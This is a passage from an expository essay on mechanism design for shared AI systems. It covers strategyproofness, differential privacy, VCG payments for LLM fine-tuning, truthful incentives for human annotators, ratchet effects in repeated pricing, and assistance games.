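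Some rules fail even this weaker test. Under the Boston mechanism for assigning school places, each school first admits children whose parents ranked it first. Suppose a popular school can take half of the children who rank it first, and a second school has just enough places for those who rank it first. A parent values the popular school at 1, the second school at 0.8 and any other at 0. An honest list gives an average of 0.5, but putting the second school first guarantees 0.8. The parent gains from misreporting in a city of any size, because the gain doesn't depend on changing anyone else's chances. Azevedo and Budish cite evidence that some parents misreport in this way, while others waste their top choices on schools their children can't get into.

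A rule provably passes the test if it treats everyone alike and nobody would prefer another person's result to their own. The possible gain from lying is then roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so it falls to about a tenth when there are a hundred times as many people. When everyone shares one result, as with a thermostat or a chatbot, nobody can prefer another person's result. In these cases, the theorem therefore covers any rule that treats everyone alike, as long as the possible reports and results are finite in number.

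Azevedo and Budish also find that, in large markets, rules that make this kind of honesty safe work almost as well as rules that let people play strategically. If a rule works well when everyone plays their best strategy, people can instead report their true preferences to software that plays that strategy for them. The results are nearly the same, provided they vary smoothly with what people believe about one another.

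These guarantees treat people's reports as independent, so they don't cover coordinated groups. A person who somehow knew that everyone else's votes were exactly tied could also still decide the outcome. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) also objects that such guarantees limit each person's gain separately and simply assume that people will be content with a nearly optimal report.

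Suppose 5,000 people share the averaging thermostat, with 1,000 at each of the five ideals. Someone who enters 30 instead of 24 warms the building by about a thousandth of a degree. But if everyone exaggerates for such tiny gains on a dial from 0 to 30, the building ends up at 20 degrees instead of 21, just as the room did with five people. Using the median prevents this because no one can gain even slightly by exaggerating.

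### Using privacy to limit influence

Differential privacy limits each person's influence even if they know all the other reports. Researchers developed it to keep published results from revealing information about individuals. A rule is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report never multiplies the probability of any set of results by more than *e*^ε. McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that this also limits what anyone can gain by lying.

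The argument takes only a few steps. Measure each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1, as lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 700 Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) do. Let *U* be a person's expected benefit from an honest report and *U*′ their expected benefit from a lie. The lie makes each result at most *e*^ε times as likely, so *U*′ is at most *e*^ε *U*. It follows that

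$$U'-U \;\le\; (1-e^{-\varepsilon})\,U' \;\le\; 1-e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.1, a lie gains at most 0.095, and if ε is 0.01, it gains slightly less than 0.01.

In return, the rule has to make some random mistakes. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism adds up the benefit people report for each option, then picks an option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of ε/2 times its total. An option whose total is *G* points below the best is therefore at most *e*^(−ε*G*/2) times as likely as the best one. With 100 options, the chance of falling more than *G* points short is at most 100*e*^(−ε*G*/2). This is 5% when *G* is about 15.2/ε, which is 152 points if ε is 0.1 and 1,520 if it is 0.01. This limit doesn't depend on how many people take part, so the limit per person falls as the group grows. The table shows the most the average person loses, with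 95% certainty.

| Number of people | If a lie gains at most 0.095 (ε = 0.1) | If a lie gains at most 0.01 (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | No guarantee |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.0015 |

Privacy therefore works poorly with a handful of annotators who judge questions about tax law, but a service with millions of users can use it and give up little.

However, the same argument shows that someone who lies, or votes without reading, loses at most ε, so the rule gives people almost no reason to be truthful or careful. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2012) addresses this in some settings by occasionally using a second rule that leaves liars worse off. Suppose a music service uses its listeners' reports to decide which songs to license for everyone. One time in a hundred, it could instead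 give each listener a selection based only on their own report. If a liar loses at least 0.2 on those occasions, their expected loss is at least 0.002. With ε at 0.001, they gain less than that by lying the rest of the time, so honesty is strictly better. This doesn't work for a shared thermostat, which can't give each person a separate temperature.

The protection also weakens quickly against groups. If *g* people change their reports together, each change can multiply the probabilities by *e*^ε, so the group can multiply them by *e*^(*g*ε). Each member can gain up to 1 − *e*^(−*g*ε). With ε at 0.01, that is 0.095 for a group of 10, 0.63 for a group of 100 and 0.99 for a group of 500. To keep the gain below 0.01 for each member of a group of 100, the developer would have to lower ε to 0.0001. The possible shortfall would then be 152,000 points, so it would take about ten million people to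 keep the average loss to 0.015. The largest recommender systems have that many users, but annotation projects don't.

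## Can payments make people report honestly?

Majority votes and medians keep people honest partly by ignoring how strongly they feel. A designer who can charge money can take strength of feeling into account, because exaggerating isn't worthwhile if it costs enough. Charges suit people who care about the outcome, such as several hospitals that share one chatbot. Paid annotators mostly care about their pay and effort, so an employer has to reward careful work instead, often without knowing the right answer.

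### Charging for influence

Suppose a provider can tune the hospitals' chatbot to give brief, gentle or detailed answers. The table shows what each style is worth to each hospital, in thousands of euros a year.

| | Brief | Gentle | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| East | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| West | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **70** | **60** | **80** |

If everyone is honest and the provider picks the style with the highest total, the hospitals get detailed answers. But North could get brief answers by claiming that they are worth 90 to it.

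The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule also picks the option with the highest reported total. It then charges each participant for the harm its presence does to the others. Without East, the provider would choose brief answers, which are worth 70 to North and West together. Detailed answers are worth only 50 to them, so East pays the difference of 20. By the same calculation, West pays 30. North pays nothing, because the others would get detailed answers without it. After these charges, each hospital has a net benefit of 10.

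If North now claims that brief answers are worth 90 to it, it gets them, but East and West lose the 70 that detailed answers would have given them. North therefore pays 70 for brief answers that are worth 70 to it, so its net gain is zero.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *v* be a participant's true benefit from each option, *R* the total benefit that the others report, and *x* the option the rule picks. The participant's net benefit is

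$$v(x) + R(x) - \max_y R(y)$$

The participant can't affect the last term, which is what the others would get without them. The first two terms add up to the total that the rule maximises if the participant is honest. An honest report therefore makes the rule choose the best outcome for that participant, whatever the others report. The rule is strategyproof and picks the best option for the group. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't forbid this because it covers only rules without payments.

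### Paying to tune a shared model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups that share the cost of fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider then trains the model to maximize the groups' total benefit minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

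They prove that groups usually gain by lying when there are no charges. For example, a group that sees some value in every answer but likes some more than others can gain by understating the value of its least favourite. This holds whatever the other groups report, as long as the tuned model still gives every answer some probability.

Their charge for group *i* is

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\theta)$$

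Here *W*₋ᵢ is the other groups' total benefit minus the training penalty, θ is the model that the provider trains for everyone, and θ₋ᵢ is the model it would have trained without group *i*. With these charges, each group does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly.

The main drawback is the extra computing. To find θ₋ᵢ, the provider has to train another model for each group, so three hospitals would need four training runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider could use versions of the model saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but gives up the strict guarantee of honesty. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may sometimes leave the provider paying a group. Switching to a different system of charges wouldn't help much because, for the most common training penalty, any other charges that make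 honesty the best policy can differ from these only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect.

Errors in measuring preferences weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the measured value of every answer is within 0.01 of the reported value, on a scale from 0 to 1, a group of 100 people can gain at most 2 by lying, compared with a possible total benefit of 100.

The researchers tested the charges on Llama 2, a small open model, with one simulated group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. A group that exaggerated its size or preferences got a model it liked better, but its charge rose by more than the benefit. Software made all the reports, and the provider chose from a limited set of blended models. The test therefore confirms that the charges work as calculated, but it doesn't show how real groups would behave.

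The method also requires an objective that adds up the groups' benefits, so it can't be used with MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes only the benefit to the least satisfied group.

### Advertisers in a chatbot's answers

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) studies advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's reply. Ordinary Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments fail here because they require finding the best possible reply, and nobody can search through all possible replies. If the chatbot gives a reply that is good but not the best, advertisers may benefit from misreporting their preferences.

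The MOSAIC auction generates a few candidate replies and picks one at random, favouring those that advertisers value highly and that the chatbot would probably give anyway. It calculates charges with a different formula, so advertisers do best by reporting honestly, however few candidates there are.

Suppose there are two candidates, and only one mentions a certain music school. Without a bid from the school, that reply has a 20% chance. A bid of *b* multiplies its odds by *e*^*b*, and the school's average charge is *b* times the new chance, minus ln(0.2*e*^*b* + 0.8). If a mention is really worth 2 to the school, it does best by bidding 2:

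| Bid | Chance of a mention | Average charge | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.93 | 0.74 |

In 1,250 simulated auctions with two advertisers each, 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to the ideal mix. This took about as much computing as five ordinary queries, far less than extra training runs would need. Advertisers can still lose out, because they may dislike the reply that their rivals' bids produce. Users don't bid, and the auction protects their interests only by favouring replies close to what the chatbot would normally say.

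### What charges can't fix

Charges measure benefit by what people would pay, which depends on how much money they have. Suppose West's budget is halved, so it would pay only half as much for each style. Detailed answers now total 60 and brief ones still total 70, so brief answers win although nobody's needs have changed. Some benefits are also hard to price. A hospital may not know what it would pay for a chatbot that is kinder to frightened patients.

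The provider must also decide what to do with the money. In the original example, East and West pay 50 in total. If the provider returned this in equal shares, North would get a third and have a reason to increase the others' charges. By claiming that brief answers are worth 79, just too little for them to win, North would raise the total to 68 and its own share from 16.7 to 22.7. The provider could instead keep the money to pay for the training, but the amount depends on how much the hospitals disagree, not on what the training costs. If all three liked detailed answers best, nobody would pay anything. *Aggregation* adds that in some complex settings such rules need subsidies.

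Groups can also avoid the charges by lying together. If East and West each claim that detailed answers are worth 300, neither claim changes the outcome on its own, so neither hospital pays. They would get detailed answers even if brief ones were really worth 200 to North. West could do the same alone by registering as two hospitals.

### Test questions

Annotators expect to be paid, so an employer can't easily charge them for influence. But it can tie part of their pay to the quality of their work. The simplest way is to mix in some comparisons whose better answer it already knows, and pay a bonus to annotators who get them right.

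The extra bonus that careful work earns on average has to be worth more to the annotator than avoiding the effort. Suppose there are two test questions and a bonus of 50 cents for getting both right. Someone who clicks at random gets the bonus 25% of the time, while a careful annotator who answers 90% of questions correctly gets it 81% of the time. Careful work earns an extra 28 cents on average, and anyone who finds the effort worse than losing 28 cents will click at random. With ten test questions and a pass mark of eight, the careful annotator passes 93% of the time and the random clicker 5%, so careful work earns an extra 44 cents on average from the same bonus.

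Adding test questions only slowly reduces the employer's loss from being unable to observe effort directly. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the risk of misjudging annotators would fall exponentially with the number of test questions, *n*, if their effort were fixed. But as the test gets more precise, annotators can safely reduce their effort to just above what it takes to pass. The employer's loss therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 100 to 10,000 test questions would reduce it by a factor of about 14.

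Liu and colleagues argue that good test questions have clear answers and look like the other questions. They suggest using the comparisons about which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

They tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each person judged which of two AI answers was safer in nine comparisons. Two of these were test questions, and people could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both of those right. Half the participants got test questions that looked like the other comparisons, while the other half got ones that openly told them which answer to pick. The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven comparisons.

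| Type of test question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells people what to pick | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better, though the gap of 11 percentage points was less than one comparison in seven. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus improved anyone's work, because everyone was offered one. With this method, the employer learned nothing new about the answers from two of every nine judgments and paid annotators up to 50% more.

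Test questions also need a right answer that nearly everyone accepts. If people honestly split 60 to 40 on a test question, the 40% would lose the bonus for giving their real opinions, and they would learn to guess what the employer thinks. If the employer uses only clear-cut questions, it learns little about how carefully people judge contested ones, where it most needs their real opinions.

### Comparing annotators with one another

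*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a way to pay for honest ratings when nobody will ever learn the right answer. The method, peer prediction, treats each person's rating as a forecast of someone else's rating and pays for the forecast's accuracy.

Paying people simply for agreeing doesn't work. To adapt the paper's example, suppose half of a chatbot's answers are sound and half are flawed. Annotators call a sound answer good 85% of the time and a flawed one 45% of the time. One annotator reads an answer and finds it bad. The answer is now more likely to be flawed, but a colleague still has a 54% chance of calling it good. If the employer paid a euro for agreement, she would earn an average of 54 cents by calling the answer good and 46 cents by honestly calling it bad.

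Under peer prediction, the employer works out how likely each rating by the colleague is, given the annotator's own rating. If she says "good", the chance that the colleague also says "good" is 71%. If she says "bad", it is 54%. The employer pays her a fixed amount, here 2 euros, plus the natural logarithm of the probability that her rating gave to what the colleague really said:

| | Colleague says "good" | Colleague says "bad" |
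|---|---|---|
| She says "good" | €1.66 | €0.76 |
| She says "bad" | €1.38 | €1.23 |

If she finds the answer bad and says so, she earns 0.54 × €1.38 + 0.46 × €1.23, or about €1.31 on average. If she calls it good instead, she earns €1.24. If she finds the answer good, she earns €1.40 on average by saying so and €1.33 by calling it bad. Honesty is her best choice as long as the colleague is honest, so the scheme is incentive-compatible but not strategyproof.

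The weakness is that annotators earn more if they all say "good" without reading anything. Each then earns €1.66 every time, compared with an average of €1.37 when everyone is honest. No annotator can gain by switching to "bad", which would earn only €1.38 while the others say "good". Everyone saying "good" is therefore just as stable as everyone being honest.

Even when colleagues are honest, this scheme rewards reading very little. Someone who always says "good" earns €1.34 on average, only about 2 cents less than someone who reads and reports honestly. Miller and colleagues note that the employer can scale up the payments to encourage effort, but this can be expensive. To make reading worthwhile for someone who values the effort at 12 cents, the employer would have to multiply the logarithm by five. If the employer also had to avoid negative payments, the average payment would rise to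 about €3 per rating.

Students who grade one another's work have exploited a similar weakness. *Aggregation* describes a scoring rule under which a student who gave every classmate 80% could get an accuracy score of 96%. Jason Hartline and colleagues redesigned the rule to maximize the difference in reward between careful and lazy grading, and the grades became more accurate.

These schemes may be easier to fund in an online community that pays in points. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) showed that a site can balance its books by charging each rater's reward to a second rater, as long as the first isn't predicting the second's rating.

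Peer prediction doesn't need a known right answer. In its basic form, however, it assumes that all annotators judge the same underlying quality and start from the same beliefs, which the employer also knows. This penalises people who know their taste is unusual. Suppose an annotator dislikes a chatty answer and expects 80% of her colleagues to call it good. She would earn €1.35 on average for honestly reporting "bad", but €1.48 for reporting "good". Miller and colleagues discuss ways to allow for differences in taste, but the employer would first have to find out what those differences are.

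### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced the Bayesian truth serum, which is meant to protect people with minority views. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions earn a separate reward.

Suppose 30% of people say a reply is too flattering, when the typical prediction was that 20% would. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. Those who said yes get ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and those who said no get ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Yes scores higher even though most people said no.

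Honest reports earn more because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. In the peer-prediction example, someone who finds an answer bad expects 46% of colleagues to agree. She knows that colleagues who find it good will predict only 29%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 37%. She therefore thinks "bad" is likely to be more common than colleagues predict.

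This works even for pure matters of taste. *Collective Revelation* gives the example of asking whether someone prefers red or white wine, but adds that the method assumes people share an understanding of how opinions are distributed. Someone who thinks almost nobody shares their view, and that everyone knows this, has no reason to expect that view to be surprisingly common. The extra prediction also adds work to every question.

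The best evidence that the method changes behaviour comes from *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. Participants saw lists of brand names and scientific terms and said which ones they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of these. Including invented items makes this a convincing test of whether people exaggerate what they know, but it is weaker evidence about AI ratings, where effort matters more and there is no objective way to catch a false opinion.

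### Using many questions at once

Later schemes remove the reward for uninformative answers by scoring each person's answers to many questions together. *Aggregation* describes a family of these schemes, which pay annotators according to the mutual information between their reports, a measure of how much one person's reports reveal about another's. If everyone always says "good", the mutual information is zero, so nobody earns anything.

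A simple version pays for agreement on the same question, minus agreement on different questions:

| What both annotators do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 62.5% | 54.5% | 8 points |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 100% | 54.5% | 45.5 points |

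The first row uses the same probabilities as the peer-prediction example. The last row assumes a chatbot that calls 65% of answers good, as the honest annotators do. Annotators who copy it earn almost six times as much as those who work honestly. The theory guarantees that people can't increase their payment by distorting their own opinions, but it doesn't cover people who share another source of information. Annotators who always favour the longer answer could profit in the same way. This weakness is serious because some contractors already let chatbots do their work.

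These schemes also need enough data to estimate how people's reports are related, and annotators may not understand them well enough to see that honest reports earn more. *Aggregation* concludes that simpler checks, such as test questions and agreement rates, are often more practical for RLHF.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model an annotator who compares two answers and chooses both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They want a payment scheme to rule out stable patterns of uninformed answers, make honesty a best choice when others are honest, and reward effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it does all three.

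### Giving accurate annotators more influence

An employer can also reward accuracy with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, began studying annotators who may lie to increase their influence over many rounds of training. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, develop the idea for services such as navigation apps. Drivers say how likely it is that one of two statements about traffic is true, and the app averages their reports, giving some drivers more weight than others. Later it learns the truth, for example from sensors in the road, and updates each driver's weight:

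$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\left(1-\alpha(q-p)^2\right)$$

Here *q* is the probability the driver reported, *p* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it wasn't, and α sets how quickly weights change. Everyone's weight falls over time, but accurate drivers' weights fall more slowly, so their share of the influence grows.

A driver who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion keeps the most weight by reporting 60%. The average squared error is then 0.24, compared with 0.28 for reporting 80% and 0.40 for reporting 100%. A small change to the rule can reward exaggeration instead. Suppose the app gave full weight to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight to those within 0.5 and none to the rest. An honest report of 60% would earn an average weight of 0.3, but reporting 80% would earn 0.6.

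Hao and Duan also prove that the app's average error approaches that of the single most accurate driver. With 50 drivers, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds, which would take about 190 years with weekly updates. After 100 rounds, the guaranteed limit is 0.42, which is too loose to be useful because an app that always answered 50% would have an error of only 0.25. The method learned much faster in the researchers' experiments, where the most accurate worker's share of the influence rose above 90% when everyone reported in every round.

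The method depends on learning the truth later, which is possible for traffic but not for whether a reply is kind or a joke is funny. If a developer used the majority's opinion instead, people with minority views would steadily lose influence. With α at 0.1, someone who honestly disagreed with the majority on 20 questions in a row, with complete confidence each time, would end up with 12% of the weight of someone who always agreed. To keep their influence, people would have to report what they expect the majority to say. Even if everyone stayed honest, giving one person over 90% of the influence makes sense for finding the best traffic reporter but not for deciding how a chatbot should treat people who want different things.

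### Annotators who also care about the outcome

Schemes that reward careful work usually assume that annotators don't care what the model learns. Test questions, for example, don't deter a careful partisan.

Peer prediction penalizes partisan votes, but the penalty is small. In the example, an annotator who finds an answer bad loses 7 cents by calling it good. To deter someone who would give up a euro to promote that answer, the employer would have to multiply the logarithm by more than 14. If the employer couldn't fine anyone, it would then pay an average of almost 9 euros per rating. It would have to pay this to every annotator because it can't tell which ones are partisans.

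## What changes when the system keeps learning from the same person?

Most of the rules so far turn one set of reports into one decision. But a shop, a feed or an AI assistant may learn from the same person for years. That person can then accept a worse result today to get better ones later, as the listener did when she skipped a ballad she liked. Whether this does harm depends mainly on whether the system's goal matches the person's. The goals conflict when a seller is trying to find out how much a customer would pay.

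### Refusing a good price

Suppose a website sells one advertising slot a day to the same bakery for two days. The slot is worth either 10 or 4 euros a day to the bakery, with equal probability, and only the bakery knows which. If the website ignores what it learns on the first day, its best plan is to price the slot at 10 euros each day, which earns an average of 10 euros over the two days.

The website could instead use the first day as a test. If the bakery accepts the first price, the website offers the slot for 10 euros the next day. If the bakery refuses, the website treats the slot as worth only 4 euros to the bakery and offers it at that price.

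Suppose the slot is worth 10 euros to the bakery and the first price is 7. If the bakery accepts, it gains 3 euros on the first day and nothing on the second. If it refuses, it gains nothing on the first day and 6 euros on the second. A bakery that cares equally about both days therefore turns down a good price. Economists call this the ratchet effect. People hold back because showing that they can pay or do more raises what others later demand of them. A classic example is the factory manager in a planned economy who avoids beating a target so that the next one won't be higher.

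The website can get the bakery to accept by lowering the first price, but a more patient bakery needs a bigger discount.

| What a euro saved tomorrow is worth to the bakery today | Highest first price it accepts if the slot is worth €10 | Website's average income with the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €10 | €12.00 | €10 |
| 50 cents | €7 | €10.50 | €10 |
| €1 | €4 | €9.00 | €10 |

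The test pays off against an impatient bakery, but against a patient one the website does better by ignoring what it learns.

### What a patient buyer costs the seller

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies the same problem over many rounds. Its motivation is online advertising, where many auctions have only one bidder and the same advertiser may want thousands of slots a day. The paper cites evidence that advertisers in search auctions bid strategically and that this lowers the seller's income. The problem arises only because the buyer comes back. If a new buyer came every time and the price depended only on earlier buyers, nobody could gain by refusing a good price.

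In their model, the seller announces a pricing algorithm and the buyer picks the best strategy against it. The item is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer. The seller's regret is the income it loses compared with charging the best fixed price to an honest buyer. A gain *t* rounds from now counts only γ*ᵗ* times as much to the buyer as a gain today. Adding up these weights over all *T* rounds gives the buyer's horizon, *T*_γ. In a long series this is about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is some buyer against whom

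$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \frac{T_\gamma}{12}$$

If γ is 0.99, the bound is only about 8, however long the series lasts. But if the buyer, like the seller, doesn't discount at all, *T*_γ equals *T*. Over a million rounds the seller then loses at least 83,000, and its average loss per round never shrinks.

The proof condenses the series into a single sale. The buyer names a value, and the seller works out how the series would have gone for a buyer with that value, then uses the result of one round picked at random. The buyer does best by naming their true value, because the series that follows from it is already the best they could get. But no single sale that makes honesty the best choice can take nearly all of every buyer's value, since buyers with high values would then name lower ones.

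A seller who offered random prices and ignored the answers when setting later ones would soon learn the buyer's value, because the buyer would have no reason to lie. But the seller can't profit from this knowledge, because a patient buyer who expects the seller to use it will stop answering honestly.

Learning can work against less patient buyers. For a buyer with a fixed value, Amin and colleagues propose starting at the highest price and lowering it slightly after each refusal. The regret is at most proportional to *T*_γ√*T*, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that a broad family of such algorithms can't do better than √*T*. It also presents an algorithm outside this family that deters buyers from refusing prices below their value, with regret within a factor of about log *T* of the lowest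 possible.

### Reacting more slowly

A seller can also discourage lies by waiting before it acts on them. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this idea into a general method for learning from people who look ahead. If the seller ignores each decision for *D* rounds, a lie costs the buyer something now but can't bring any benefit until *D* rounds later. With benefits between 0 and 1 per round, everything from that point on is worth at most γ^*D*/(1 − γ) to the buyer today. The buyer will therefore never give up more than ε in any round if the delay is at least

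$$D = T_\gamma \ln\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon}, \qquad T_\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The table shows the delay that keeps people honest to within 0.01.

| γ | Buyer's horizon | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 |

The simplest way to build in a delay of 70 rounds is to run 70 copies of an ordinary learning algorithm in rotation, so that each learns only from its own rounds. This can multiply the loss from learning by 70. For a buyer with a fixed value, Haghtalab and colleagues have a method that loses less. The seller tests one price, then for a while charges a price low enough that the buyer has no reason to refuse, then tests again. The seller loses less revenue per round of waiting as the search goes on, because the low price moves closer to the buyer's true value. The total regret is at most proportional to log *T* + *T*_γ log *T*_γ,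 so the buyer's patience adds to the loss from a long search instead of multiplying it.

The seller also has to allow for the small lies that remain. If an item is worth between 0 and 1 euro to the buyer, the seller first tests a price of 50 cents. If the buyer accepts, the seller concludes only that the item is worth at least 25 cents. Each test therefore rules out a quarter of the remaining range instead of half, and it takes about 16 tests instead of 7 to narrow the range to a cent.

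No delay is long enough for a buyer who doesn't discount the future at all, which agrees with the lower bound. Delay also slows the response to honest evidence. If someone watches 50 videos a day, a feed with a delay of 922 videos would take more than two weeks to respond to a new interest. Most viewers want their feed to learn, so a wait that long might be acceptable only for those trying to trick the system.

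### Acting as a teacher

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the case of fully shared interests. In its model, now often called an assistance game, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

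Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour would learn only that θ is below 0.5, so it would act on 0.25, the average of the remaining possibilities, and make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| What the person makes | Benefit from own work | What the robot makes | Benefit from the robot's work | Total |
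|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.10. Making one of each is a misreport, because the person would have made two staples based on preference alone, but it gives the robot the information it needs. In general, someone who prefers staples gets 92(1 − θ) by making two staples and 51 by making one of each, so making one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. Likewise, someone who prefers paperclips does better by making one of each when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. A robot that accounts for this will still respond to each choice in the same way, so neither side has a reason to change.

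Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a map while it learned which places they like. In one case, a person who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little else. A person who was teaching visited both of the good places. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, robots that had watched the teaching routes made better decisions afterwards. Teaching worked best when the robot expected people to be fairly consistent but not perfect. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn, even when this gives those users a somewhat worse immediate result.

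*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games, which made it possible to study larger ones. In the solutions, the person acts to teach the robot, the robot interprets those actions as teaching, and the person is better off as a result.

### When the robot misjudges the teacher

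A robot can't always tell whether someone is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it does more harm to wrongly assume that a person is teaching or to wrongly assume that they aren't. In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

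Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, it still gives a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes the grass is certainly forbidden.

To see how these conclusions affect the time lost, suppose that asking the person takes 1 minute and that avoiding the grass needlessly adds 6 minutes of detours. The robot that assumes the person is an ordinary walker expects to lose 2 minutes if it doesn't ask, so it will ask, but the robot that assumes the person is a teacher won't. The table shows the average number of minutes lost.

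| | Person is just walking | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes an ordinary walker | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Robot assumes a teacher | 1.5 | 0 |

Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is the worse mistake here, and Milli and Dragan prove that it is never the less harmful one in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. Their proof compares pairings of the two. A teacher does best with a robot that expects teaching. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because teaching is meant to help that robot. An ordinary person does best with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour. An ordinary person with a robot that expects a teacher is therefore the worst combination.

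They then tested the two kinds of robot on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved through a grid where each tile colour was either safe or lost them points. Some earned a bonus only for their own route. Others also earned the points another person would get after watching them, so they had a reason to teach. As the theory predicted, the robot built on the assumption that people were teaching did worst with people who were not.

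Even with people who had a reason to teach, the robot that expected ordinary behaviour did at least as well as the robot that expected teaching. The difference was too small to count as a finding in this case, but the theory had predicted a clear advantage for the robot that expected teaching. One reason is that people varied, and only 70% of the would-be teachers were described better by the model of a teacher than by the model of an ordinary person. In simulations, this variation cut the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90%, which explains only part of the result. Giving that robot a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help, because a model that better predicts what people do can still be worse for working out what they want.

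The experiment is small and the task artificial, but it supports caution in interpreting the behavior of users who train their feeds. A system that treated every skipped video as a deliberate signal would misestimate the preferences of someone who skipped one only to answer the phone.

### One assistant, several people

Conflict returns when several people share an assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people work and then tries to maximise their total benefit. Gibbard's theorem applies because a demonstration works like a ballot, so any acceptable rule will sometimes reward people who misreport their preferences.

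They also worked out the best misreport against a common method, in which the robot imitates the average of what people show it. As with the averaging thermostat, people exaggerate just enough to pull the average to what they want, or as close as they can. A computer can quickly find the route or sequence of actions that does this, so the calculation isn't hard enough to protect the robot.

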